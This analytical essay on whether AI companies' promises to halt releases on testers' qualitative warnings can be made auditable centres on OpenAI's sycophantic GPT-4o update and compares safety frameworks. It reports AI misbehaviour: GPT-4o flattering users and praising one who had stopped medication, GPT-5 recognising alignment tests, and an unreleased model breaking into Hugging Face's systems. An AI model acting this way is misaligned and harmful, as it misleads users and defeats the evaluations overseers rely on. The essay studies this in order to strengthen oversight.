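# Can a Promise to Halt an AI Release on Qualitative Warning Signs Be Made Credible and Auditable?

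## The promise to stop a release on a tester's impression

AI companies test a new model before release and set conditions it must meet, called launch criteria. Under a hard criterion, the company compares a score with a limit fixed in advance, and the model passes only if it meets that limit. For example, it may give harmful answers to no more than one in a hundred prompts from a standard set. A soft criterion relies on human judgement of evidence that has no agreed measure. For example, if a tester talks with a chatbot for an afternoon and comes away uneasy, that unease can count against a release.

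In May 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publicly promised to block releases on the basis of testers' impressions, even when its measurements looked good. A week earlier it had released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, although some of its own testers thought the model was behaving slightly oddly. It withdrew the update within days. Outsiders will find it hard to hold OpenAI to the promise, because it depends on impressions, and the people who form them work for the company that wants to launch.

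### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's postmortem of 2 May, is the fullest official account of the April update to GPT-4o. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. OpenAI had by then released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. For each update, its engineers train an existing model further, first on examples of ideal answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together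 weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI put each candidate model through four kinds of checks. In offline evaluations, it ran the model on stored sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers used the model at length to get a feel for its behavior. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users and with high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress rather than to stop a release. Finally, it gave the model to some users in small A/B tests and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and usage patterns.

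The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, discouraged it. Some expert testers worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had noticed a real fault but described it imprecisely, and by OpenAI's account the hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy.

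A flag is a report from a tester or any other employee that something about a model seems wrong. OpenAI has said it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because of positive signals from users. This was an override, a decision to release a model despite an unresolved flag or an adverse recommendation. In his own post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) judged the override to be the biggest mistake of the affair, ahead of anything that went wrong in training.

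The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began moving users back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected reports from users, including one from a user whom the model praised after they described stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls.

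*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The update, known inside the company as HH, had stood out among the candidates in A/B tests, where users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which the reporters say happened before the release.

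That seems to conflict with OpenAI's postmortem, but both accounts may be accurate if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. In that case, the testers' warning was more precise than OpenAI's account suggests, and the details were lost before they reached the people who decided on the release.

### What OpenAI promised, and what would make it worth something

In the postmortem, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and listed changes to its process. OpenAI would now treat behaviour issues, such as hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as "blocking concerns" in its safety review. It conceded that such issues might not be perfectly quantifiable, but its central promise was to block launches on the strength of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even if A/B tests and similar metrics were favourable. It also listed an optional "alpha" phase,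 in which volunteer users would in some cases try a model before launch.

The wording is open to interpretation. Under the same heading, OpenAI spoke of "weighing both quantitative and qualitative signals" at each launch, and a company can weigh a tester's concern, decide it is minor and release the model. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critique written days later, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) found no specific commitment to avoid making the same wrong call again, though he accepted that OpenAI had given qualitative testing at least some form of power to block a release.

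The value of a promise to stop a release on a tester's impression depends on three separate questions. The first is whether the company can specify the criterion so that people who know the facts would agree on whether a launch met it. The second is whether anyone can enforce it, so that managers who want to launch do not argue the tester's warning away. The third is whether outsiders can check that the company applied it. A company might write a precise criterion and ignore it, or honour a vague one in good faith and be unable to prove it.

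A promise is credible if outsiders have reason to expect the company to keep it when doing so goes against the company's interests. This condition matters because a company does not need a promise to hold back a model it does not want to release. A promise is auditable if an outsider, given specified evidence, could determine whether the company kept it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give some idea of the pressure to launch a model despite a tester's unease. By April 2025 the share of people who came back to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the product team, and HH did well on it. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back only to GG, a version from March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them, but returning to a still earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science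 and coding. In October 2025, five months after the promise, the head of ChatGPT told all staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". The attached goals included a 5% rise in daily users by the end of the year.

### What outsiders can see

Suppose a company has made the promise and is deciding whether to release a finished model. There are four possible cases, depending on whether a tester has raised a flag and whether the company releases the model.

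| | The company launches | The company does not launch |
|---|---|---|
| **A tester raised a flag** | It kept the promise if it resolved the flag first, and broke it if it overrode a flag that met the criterion. Outsiders see an ordinary launch. | It kept the promise, if the flag was the reason. Outsiders usually see nothing. |
| **No tester raised a flag** | The promise required nothing. Outsiders see an ordinary launch. | It had another reason, such as cost or weak results. Outsiders usually see nothing. |

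Outsiders can tell whether a company released a model or stopped its release, at least when they know that the model exists. They rarely learn whether a tester had an impression that should have stopped the release. An uneventful launch is therefore consistent with the company either keeping or breaking its promise.

Counting a company's launches reveals little about whether it keeps its promise. Suppose a company prepares twenty updates in a year, and two draw serious flags that nobody resolves. It launches eighteen if it keeps its promise and twenty if it ignores the flags, but an outsider who does not know how many updates were prepared cannot tell from either number whether it kept the promise. Waiting for harm is also a poor way to check. A model launched despite a flag may turn out fine, so no harm exposes the breach, and a model that later goes badly wrong may have given its testers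 no cause for concern.

The GPT-4o episode became an exception because users noticed the fault within days and OpenAI chose to explain it. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared earlier in the same week. In it, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. Had OpenAI stopped there, the public record would have shown a training mistake and no override. The public learns of withheld models even less often, though OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

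Three months after the rollback, former technology officials at American federal agencies, writing for Georgetown Law, tried to establish whether OpenAI had carried out its corrective actions, but could not. OpenAI had published summaries of its fixes without technical detail and had not arranged independent verification. The officials' open questions closely match what an auditor would need to know: who authorised the April release, what threshold applied to it, how the update had scored, which internal reports described sycophantic behaviour, and how the company responded to them.

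When records are missing, people guess at motives. In the essay *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025), a researcher who works on model training, noted that a surprising number of respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made GPT-4o sycophantic on purpose and backed down only because of the reaction. Lambert thought they were mistaking an error in training and evaluation for malice. That is probably right, given how quickly OpenAI reversed course, but a company with an auditable promise would not have to rely on others to interpret its actions charitably.

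### Whether an impression should be able to stop a launch

The best argument for soft criteria is that someone has to think of a fault before anyone can write a test for it. OpenAI conceded in its postmortem that "Our evals won't catch everything". A person with no checklist can notice what nobody thought to measure. *From Feelings to Metrics*, a 2026 paper on how users informally try out language models, infers from the popularity of the habit that it captures valuable things that benchmarks miss. Popularity is weak evidence for that. The GPT-4o case is better evidence, because the testers' unease was the only pre-launch check that indicated a problem. But it is a weaker example of an unforeseeable fault, because Anthropic, a competitor, had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out. OpenAI could have had a hard test in place and did not.

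Soft criteria also offer some protection when a company, or the model itself, has adapted to the measurements. *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of case reports on misbehaving models, reads the GPT-4o update as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The details of the update support that reading. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data both to train the model and, in A/B tests, to evaluate it, though it relied only partly on this data in each case. A model that had learned to win users' approval was bound to do well in those tests. The testers' judgement was valuable because the model had not been trained on it.

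A more recent difficulty is that models can recognise a test. Apollo Research reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, showed awareness in 14% of samples that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intend. Apollo could not rule out that the model behaved better in its tests than it would in use, although it found no consistent link between awareness and honesty within any single test environment. OpenAI cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document it published with the model to report tests and known problems, that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Long, unscripted sessions with a tester look more like ordinary use than a fixed set of prompts does, but a model might recognise a tester too.

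One objection to such a promise is that testers' impressions can be arbitrary. Lambert, who thought the testers had been right about GPT-4o, also wrote that "Relying on qualitative judgments feels risky!" Odd models are common in development, and people trying to work out what is wrong with one can talk themselves into either verdict. Testers try different tasks and judge the answers by their own standards, so whether a model is flagged may depend on who tested it. Taste is a particular problem in judging personality, because a handful of designers who find a model's manner grating may be protecting users or may just prefer a different style. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users objected strongly enough that the company restored it, and that OpenAI later acknowledged that some of them preferred its conversational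 style. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Delaying a release also has drawbacks. According to Lambert, OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. If any one person's discomfort could halt a model that does well on nearly all of them, the company would hold back real improvements over false alarms, and managers would soon learn to discount the testers. A criterion nobody can measure also makes it easier to disguise decisions made on other grounds. A company that is short of computing power, or that wants to time a launch against a rival's, could cite a vague concern about behaviour and be praised for caution. The same vagueness would let it dismiss a genuine concern and release the model.

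These objections are strongest against a rule that any unease stops any launch. They are much weaker against a duty to investigate the unease before launching, which is the minimum Mowshowitz asks for, although he would go further and give testers a veto. Under such a duty, a false alarm takes a few days to investigate. In April 2025, a few days spent asking why HH felt wrong might well have identified the problem the team was reportedly already discussing on Slack.

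### How an impression becomes a test

Once people know what prompted a tester's soft flag, they can often build a measurement for it, and that measurement can become a hard criterion for later models. OpenAI said in the postmortem that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. Three months later, its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported the results. On a fixed set of messages resembling real traffic, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on live traffic, the standard model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI published no passing mark, so the figures show improvement but not what score would have stopped the launch.

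Other concerns now have evaluations too. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot, which the company had described in the August card as particularly hard to measure.

The new test then has the weaknesses of any other hard criterion. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal while training GPT-5, so a low score afterwards partly shows that the training hit its target, and is weaker evidence that the target was the right one. The measurement on live traffic offers some reassurance, because OpenAI did not choose those conversations in advance. Tests also become less useful as models improve. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI had retired some of its older evaluations because recent models scored too close to perfect to be told apart.

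*FIGS* (2026), a study of sycophancy in longer conversations, shows how much a plausible test can miss. It put eight models through 390 scenarios that invite sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserves validation. Of the failures that its graders cited, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a test that scored only first replies would have missed nearly all of them. Instructing the models to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, and GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1%. But on the scenarios where the user deserved validation, the same instruction raised Astra's failure rate from 0.9% to 15.5%, and the rate rose for the other seven models too. A company that made the sycophancy score its launch criterion would have passed a model that more often withheld deserved validation, and would have needed a tester's impression that something was wrong to catch the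 problem.

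## What companies' commitments leave open, and how to write one that can be checked

When a company promises to act on testers' impressions, the wording determines how easily it can excuse itself later. A reader can find the gaps by asking what triggers the commitment, what evidence counts, who decides, what must then happen, what exceptions the company allows itself, and what it discloses and when. If the commitment leaves any of these open, the company can settle it on launch day, when it has the most reason to choose a convenient answer.

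OpenAI's promise of May 2025 leaves most of the questions open. The trigger is a behaviour issue, such as hallucination, but OpenAI did not say how serious the issue must be. Every model hallucinates sometimes, so the promise could block every launch or none, depending on how strictly it is read. Qualitative signals count as evidence, but OpenAI did not specify whose signals or how many testers must agree. It promised to "explicitly approve model behavior for each launch" but did not say who would give approval. The consequence is the clearest part, because a company either launches a model or holds it back, but OpenAI set no condition for lifting a block, so one could last any length of time.

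OpenAI listed no exceptions and hardly needed any, because its promise to weigh signals already left it room to launch. It also promised to explain known limitations, even when announcing a small update. Users would learn from this about faults OpenAI had decided to accept, but not that testers had objected or that OpenAI had blocked a launch.

### What the safety frameworks cover

Companies have written at greater length about catastrophes in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they assess severe risks and what they will do about them. OpenAI has two. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy on the most dangerous capabilities, and version 2 dates from 15 April 2025, nine days before the GPT-4o rollout began. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which followed in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the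 European Union. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. The table applies the six questions to all three frameworks.

| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers it?** | A model reaches a "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. | The risk that remains after safeguards exceeds an "acceptable" level. | A model crosses a threshold for chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, or automated research. |
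| **What evidence counts?** | Automated tests, expert testing and "holistic judgment". | Much the same mix. | Anything Anthropic considers relevant. It fixes no tests in advance. |
| **Who decides?** | The chief executive or a delegate. The board may reverse the decision. | The same people. | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. |
| **What must then happen?** | OpenAI adds safeguards before release, and during development for Critical models. | OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures reduce the risk. | Anthropic keeps certain protections and explains in a public report why it is going ahead. It must delay only in scenarios that depend on its rivals. |
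| **What exceptions are there?** | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. | None. | It needs few, because most of the policy does not require a delay. |
| **What does the company disclose?** | Test results and its reasons for deployment, for major launches, with redactions. | Details of its assessments when a model launches, and material changes to the framework within 30 days. | A Risk Report every three to six months. It discloses that it has made redactions, and at least 200 employees see the full text. |

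The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework centers on critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Before the general release of a model that has reached one of these levels, the company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must find the argument adequate. Google DeepMind does not set the criteria for adequacy in advance, so that body has about as much discretion as OpenAI's chief executive.

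None of these texts would catch a fault like the one in GPT-4o. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI tracks only capabilities that it can build evaluations to measure. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework to handle it through other policies. The Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation and has a lower bar for harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, has set no risk tiers for it, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal effects.

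OpenAI's promise of May 2025 therefore covers faults that the frameworks do not, namely those that OpenAI cannot measure well and that do not kill thousands of people. But OpenAI did not back the promise with any of the procedures it had built for catastrophes.

### How much the frameworks pin down

That process is less strict than it appears. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its Preparedness Framework, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level, but the framework does not list them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, then considers the results along with everything else it knows, including how sound the tests were. It has good reason to do so, because a badly designed test can give a reassuring score. But an outsider who obtained the scores still could not work out whether the model had crossed the threshold.

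Commitments about safeguards are loose in the same way. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, welcomed the clearer structure but objected that OpenAI had set no level of assurance for safeguards, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". This objection is mostly right. OpenAI must be satisfied that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it does not say whether that means one failure in a thousand attempts or one in a million. It does require its staff to choose an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so a level may exist inside the company, but outsiders cannot hold OpenAI to a level they have not seen.

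Under one of the strictest clauses in the framework, if a model reaches Critical capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out such capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The slowdown was also a response to a separate incident, in which another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some training and evaluation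 of Astra continued under stricter security. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the first model to meet the Critical threshold.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI obeyed the clause, because OpenAI decides when a model has reached the threshold that triggers the duty to halt, and it also specifies the safeguards that end that duty. The April 2025 version included a High standard but no Critical one, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify" its practices for documenting the safety of training runs.

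OpenAI deserves some credit for delaying valuable work and telling the public within days. But it decided afresh what the situation required, and an outsider could not have predicted from the clause alone which training runs would stop or for how long.

An assessment of twelve companies' frameworks from December 2025 suggests that such gaps are normal. The assessors used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to score how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and govern that process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The assessors found the commitments so vague that readers could not easily predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have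 closed much of the gap without new science.

These percentages are scores for documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents. The weights reflect the assessors' view of what matters. The criteria come from industries with decades of practice, so a young industry was always likely to score badly. The assessment also came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and before OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework. The most important finding here, that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept a commitment, does not depend on the exact scores.

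### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023. The framework defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, and Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if the protections were not ready in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

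The company's main reason was a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do, and if one stops while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of development. The developer that stops also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund report a further reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the website of the research organisation GovAI. Under the old policy, finding that a model had reached a higher level could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to make that finding.

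That incentive would affect any commitment to stop a launch. If raising a flag hurts the company, managers have a reason to discourage it, so a strictly worded commitment may lead to fewer honest reports.

Anthropic replaced the pause with several weaker or different commitments. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. It commits unilaterally to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and at higher levels it mostly commits to investigate and report. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments", and it grades its own progress. Each Risk Report must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and must cover some models that it uses only internally. After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic (2026) added in version 3.1 that it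 remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, a freedom any company has without a policy.

Williams and Freund set out the case against the change. Under the old commitment, launching without adequate protections would have damaged Anthropic's reputation more, and a pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. They doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk, followed by a launch, would cause the same reaction. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the pause was binding. Other companies may now weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in return. Anthropic could also have kept more promises that do not depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability. It still chooses its own goals and redactions, and it must get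 outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances.

Williams and Freund still came to support the change on balance, because they had never thought a pause likely and the old policy contained an escape clause. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it whenever a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In a real conflict, the company could have paused and fallen behind, or invoked the clause and argued that its own contribution to the danger was small. Williams and Freund would rather a company admit its constraints than maintain a promise it will not honour.

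Version 3.0 is easier to audit, because anyone can see whether a Risk Report has appeared within six months. But it restrains Anthropic much less, because the company can launch a risky model and satisfy the policy by explaining itself. The argument from collective action has little force against a promise like OpenAI's. Delaying a change to a chatbot's personality by a week would at worst lose OpenAI a few users, and would not let a reckless competitor determine how AI develops.

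### Clauses that depend on rivals

The Preparedness Framework also says OpenAI may lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Outsiders would therefore know that OpenAI had used the clause, but they would have trouble checking its estimate of overall risk, and a company in a hurry will tend to conclude that it adds little to the risk that already exists.

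Anthropic's current clauses work in the other direction, starting from a policy that rarely requires a delay and adding stricter duties if rivals' conduct permits. Anthropic commits to delays only for what it calls highly capable models, those that could automate its own research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. If a competitor has adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

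Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. Outsiders will know even less, since the conditions depend on models that rivals have not released. The company did add one useful check, which requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, to approve the Risk Report if comparisons with other developers play a major role in a decision to go ahead.

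Google DeepMind's framework has a broader reservation. The company recommends its protocols to the whole industry and may make its own adoption of them depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

OpenAI did not include such a clause in its May 2025 promise or in the Frontier Governance Framework. Adding one to the promise would be a mistake. If a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking their medication, that person is no better off because a competitor's chatbot would have done the same.

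### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, analyses the choice lawmakers face between precise and open wording. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, lawmakers decide what the law requires before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court decides much of this afterwards, when it judges what a particular driver did.

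A rule takes a lot of work to write, because the lawmaker has to study road conditions in advance and choose a number. A standard is easy to write but hard to use, because drivers have to guess what a court will think and the court has to investigate each case from the beginning. Kaplow concluded that rules make more sense when the same situation comes up often, since lawmakers do the study once and everyone benefits from it many times. Standards suit situations that are rare or vary widely.

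A hard criterion is a rule in Kaplow's sense, and a soft criterion is a standard. Anthropic's records show how difficult rules can be to follow in a field that changes quickly. In October 2024 the company listed four ways it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It had also replaced some placeholder tasks without updating the policy, run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed the tests in one area to show the safety margin the policy called for. If Anthropic had promised only to test its models regularly, nobody could have detected the three-day delay.

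Anthropic thought all four lapses posed minimal risk, and it concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and make its policy more flexible. It extended the interval to six months. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These changes were reasonable, but the company had learned that precise wording exposes small breaches, and it responded by making its wording less precise. Any company that drafts a launch criterion will be tempted to do the same.

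Precise wording can also fail because the thing it describes is hard to define. Version 3.0 set a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1. In version 3.4, it considered a case where AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress decline, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

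Courts make standards more precise in a similar way. Once a court has held that 50 miles an hour was excessive on an icy road, later drivers and judges have something to compare with. After enough decisions, the standard may work almost like a rule, without anyone having to foresee every case at the start. Anthropic settled its puzzle as a hypothetical, which is easier than waiting for a real case. Either way, the decision-maker has to publish reasons, and later decision-makers have to treat them as a guide.

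OpenAI has set one precedent. After the GPT-4o update, it concluded that good signals from users had not justified overriding its testers. A manager who wanted to use A/B test results to justify launching another doubtful model would have to explain why that model was different. But if OpenAI resolved testers' later warnings in private, only its own staff could use those decisions as precedents.

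For launches, Kaplow's test supports leaving the tester's judgement as a standard and writing rules for the rest of the process. OpenAI releases models often, and at every launch someone has to choose testers, collect their views and make a decision. These steps hardly vary, so OpenAI can write rules for them once. The faults do vary, so a rule that describes the last fault will probably miss the next one.

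OpenAI has already written a procedure of this mixed kind for security. When its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. People on those teams judge the alert, but if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it was false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

### The promise rewritten

A version of the May 2025 promise along these lines might read as follows.

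> Before OpenAI offers a new or changed ChatGPT model to the public, including users in A/B tests, ten testers named before testing begins each use the model for at least four hours without seeing its scores. Each tester then records a verdict of "ready" or "not ready" and attaches the conversations behind it. Testers record "not ready" if the model's behaviour could mislead, manipulate or harm users, or if its manner has changed in a way that troubles them, even if they cannot explain why. If two testers record "not ready", or one reports a danger of serious harm, OpenAI withholds the model until a named reviewer with no responsibility for the product or its launch date finds the cause and states in writing, with reasons, either that OpenAI has removed the behaviour or that it is harmless. Scores on existing tests, users' ratings and rivals' launches do not count as reasons, and if the reviewer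 is unsure, OpenAI keeps withholding the model. The chief executive may set this rule aside only to repair or replace a model that is already harming users, and must sign the decision. Within 14 days of each release, OpenAI publishes the number of "not ready" verdicts, the concern behind each and the reviewer's reasons. Every six months, it publishes how many models entered testing, how many it withheld and how often the chief executive set the rule aside.

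The numbers are examples. OpenAI could choose twelve testers or three verdicts, as long as it did so before anyone had seen the model.

In April 2025, the result would have depended on whether two testers were willing to write "not ready". Some had already voiced unease about the model, so two such verdicts seem likely. The testers would not have had to identify sycophancy or agree on how to describe the problem. Those verdicts would have prevented OpenAI from launching on the basis of users' ratings, and the reviewer would have had to look for the cause of the testers' unease.

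The exception is based on the same episode. OpenAI needed to replace the faulty update quickly, and a rule requiring ten testers to spend four hours on every change would have left users with the faulty version for longer.

Examples help testers and auditors to read the criterion in the same way, and OpenAI could add real cases to them over time.

| What happens in testing | Does it block the launch? | Why |
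|---|---|---|
| The model congratulates a user who has stopped taking medication and hears radio signals through the walls. One tester reports a danger of serious harm. | Yes | One report of serious harm is enough. |
| Three testers find the model's manner wrong and record "not ready", but cannot say what bothers them. Its scores are excellent. | Yes | Two verdicts are enough, and existing scores do not count against them. |
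| Two testers catch the model claiming to have read documents that it never opened, and record "not ready". | Yes | The behaviour could mislead users. |
| Two testers find a new, less flattering model cold and record "not ready". | Yes, until the reviewer decides | The reviewer can clear the model with written reasons if its manner is harmless. |
| One tester dislikes the model's shorter answers and records "not ready". The other nine record "ready". | No | A single verdict without a danger of serious harm is not enough, but OpenAI still publishes it. |
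| The model does worse than its predecessor on a coding test. All ten testers record "ready". | No | A drop in a score is a matter for a hard criterion. |

An auditor with the testers' records could check most of this without judging what makes a good chatbot. The auditor would need to establish when OpenAI named the testers, how many recorded "not ready", and whether the reviewer signed a statement before the release. The six-monthly figures would also show how many models OpenAI had prepared, including those it did not launch.

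### What the rewriting loses

The original promise is much broader than the rewritten criterion because it covers any qualitative signal, whether from an engineer, a volunteer in an alpha test or a member of the Model Behavior team. The rewritten criterion counts only ten people's verdicts. If another employee notices something alarming on the evening before a launch, OpenAI can ignore the warning and still comply. OpenAI could count any employee's report, but in a large company almost any model could then easily draw two objections.

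The criterion also misses faults that develop slowly. A tester who spends an afternoon with a chatbot is unlikely to discover that people grow dependent on it over several weeks. OpenAI could require longer sessions, but that would slow releases. The testing itself is cheap. Ten testers working four hours each would spend 40 hours on each model, so even twenty candidate models would take 800 hours, less than half of one person's working year. Delays while the reviewer looks for a cause would cost far more, especially if the fault is subtle or the testers were mistaken.

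A verdict of "ready" or "not ready" also hides mild concerns. If nine testers each felt slightly uneasy but decided that this did not justify stopping a launch, the record would look the same as if none of them had any concerns. Testers may also hesitate to record "not ready" if they know that two such verdicts can delay their colleagues' work. OpenAI chooses the testers, and over time it could replace those who object with people who are easier to satisfy.

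Some of the vagueness has moved to the reviewer, who has to decide whether a behaviour is harmless. An outsider can confirm that the reviewer gave reasons, but not whether they were good. The meaning of "harmless" would become clearer only after a number of decisions had been published. Until then, a company's best way to evade the criterion would be to appoint a lenient reviewer.

Finally, OpenAI would be less willing to sign the rewritten commitment, because launching over its testers' objections would be a breach, and the testers' records would prove it. Under the May 2025 wording, the company can launch anyway and say that it weighed the objections.

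## How drug developers fix a stopping rule before the results

Drug companies often have to stop projects that their own staff want to continue. A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I mainly tests safety and dosage, phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and phase III tests it on many more patients to produce the evidence that regulators need. Between phases the company decides whether to pay for the next phase or drop the drug, which is called a go/no-go decision. *Model‐based Drug Development* (Lalonde, Kowalski and colleagues, 2007) reports that fewer than one in ten compounds that enter trials reach the market, so most projects end in a decision to stop.

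An independent data monitoring committee may halt a trial while it is running, but the company makes the go/no-go decision. Many companies now write the rule for that decision before the trial starts.

### Minimum and desired properties

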